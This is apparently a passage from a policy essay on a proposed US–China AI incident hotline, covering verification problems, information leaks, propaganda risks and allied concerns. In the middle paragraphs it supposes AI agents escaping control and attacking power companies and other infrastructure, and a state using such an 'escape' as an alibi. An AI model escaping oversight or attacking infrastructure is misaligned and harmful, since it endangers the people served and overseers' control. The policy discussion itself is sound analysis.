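The two countries had already tried out the idea. Around New Year 2000, Russian officers joined Americans at an air force base in Colorado in case the Y2K computer bug set off false alarms. But the permanent centre never opened. Negotiators could not agree on taxes or on who would be liable for damage, and relations later worsened over American missile defences. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev revived the plan in 2009 without success.

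The planners in 2000 had a building, a staffing scheme and a clear idea of what to report, because a missile launch is a well-understood event. By mid-November 2026, the AI channel had no publicly known equivalent of any of these. A summit announcement is therefore weak evidence that anybody will answer an alert, and it would be a mistake to treat the September agreement as having already provided reassurance.

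One practical advantage of the AI channel is that it needs no shared building or direct feed from anyone's sensors. A better model is the older pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The United States and Russia (at first the Soviet Union) have each run one in their own capital since 1988, and the two offices exchange notifications in agreed formats. A similar pair of offices for AI could start with a short list of incidents and send a weekly test message, which would also show each side that the other's office was still staffed.

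### Leaks, propaganda and false alibis

Warning China might help Chinese hackers. If the Americans describe a flaw in common software before their own hospitals have fixed it, hackers could use the description to attack those hospitals. The Americans could wait until a fix is available and then tell everyone, but a delay of a few weeks could be harmful if criminals already know about the flaw. They could also send only what the recipient needs in order to act, as intelligence agencies do. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

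Some of the information would belong to others. A warning that drew on a British report, for example, would need British consent under originator control. Sharing test results might also make developers more guarded about letting an institute test their models. Adan and colleagues saw that risk even in sharing results within the Network, and it would be greater if the results went to a rival's government.

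Another fear is that Beijing could use an American warning as propaganda, publishing it as proof that American models are unsafe. Chinese officials have the same worry about Washington, since Howard Lutnick used CAISI's findings about DeepSeek to argue against relying on foreign AI. The two governments could agree to keep reports confidential for a fixed period. Even without such an agreement, the damage would often be small, because serious incidents tend to become public. AISI disclosed an embarrassing accident of its own within a week, so telling Beijing privately a few days earlier would have given Chinese media little they wouldn't soon have had anyway.

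Reports that nobody can verify are a more serious problem. A warning might be false, and a state might use the channel to excuse a real attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, said that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not deliberate. A government could easily say by phone that an agent had escaped, but one that had ordered the attack would say the same thing.

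The rival can test some claims. If American officials identify the servers running the AI agents that are attacking a Chinese power company and say they will shut the agents down within the hour, Chinese engineers can see whether the traffic stops. The Americans could also explain how the agents got in. Doing so would help the company and would ruin a deliberate operation, so it would be credible evidence that the attack was an accident. The excuse also could not be used indefinitely, because a rival would stop believing a country that reported the same kind of accident three times against valuable targets.

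Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua's CISS, makes a related argument for starting a notification system before trust exists. He told The Straits Times that the two sides need only recognise that they share certain vulnerabilities. Named contacts and agreed categories of incident would help establish the facts in the first hours of a crisis. He is right that rivals can run such a system, but acting on a warning still takes some trust. An official who doubts the sender will want to check the warning first, and a fast-moving cyberattack may not leave time for that.

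Informing China could also trouble the allies. In September 2026 the White House was reported to be keeping new models from British testers, and in November Bessent spoke of discussing with China how to test models before release. Testing methods are much less sensitive than access to the models, but a British official might still have questioned the value of being an ally. Washington could reduce this concern by telling its partners in advance what it planned to share.

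### Talks alongside allied pacts

The talks with China went ahead although Beijing had several new reasons to walk away. On 8 September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying models, and Bessent met He twelve days later. In October, Britain and Canada announced their use of Five Eyes channels. The United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and Washington tightened its chip controls that week, yet Xi greeted Trump at the airport with a hug on 18 November. These events contradict any strong claim that exclusion blocks cooperation.

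Exclusion may still have done harm. Nobody knows what China would have agreed to if the allies had included it from the start. Without the closed channels, the incident line might have opened in October with staff and a list of incidents, or the negotiations might have gone the same way. The United States and China held no official AI dialogue between May 2024 and September 2026, a period that covers the Network's launch and most of its existence. Exclusion may have contributed to that gap, although the change of American president and the trade war of 2025 are more obvious causes.

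China also had strong reasons to talk that were unrelated to AI safety. It wanted to slow the American chip controls and extend a trade truce due to end in January. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, described Trump as "Xi's best option" in The Straits Times. A government that needs something will negotiate with governments it distrusts. Suspicion can even be a reason to talk, because a hotline is more useful between states that fear each other than between states that trust each other.

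The agreements so far, to exchange views and set up a line, commit neither side to telling the other anything damaging. Distrust caused by exclusion would matter more when China has to decide whether to believe an American explanation, or whether to admit that one of its own models has escaped. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told The Straits Times that a notification mechanism would be easy to achieve, but he questioned whether the two sides would use it effectively. He also expected it to do little to reduce competition. Suspicion might do harm in that competition that nobody would notice in the talks.

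The sequence is also an imperfect test of how China responds to allied safety channels, because only the British–Canadian announcement concerned them, and China is not known to have reacted to it. If China had broken off the talks in November, the chip controls would have been a more likely reason than anything the Five Eyes were sharing.
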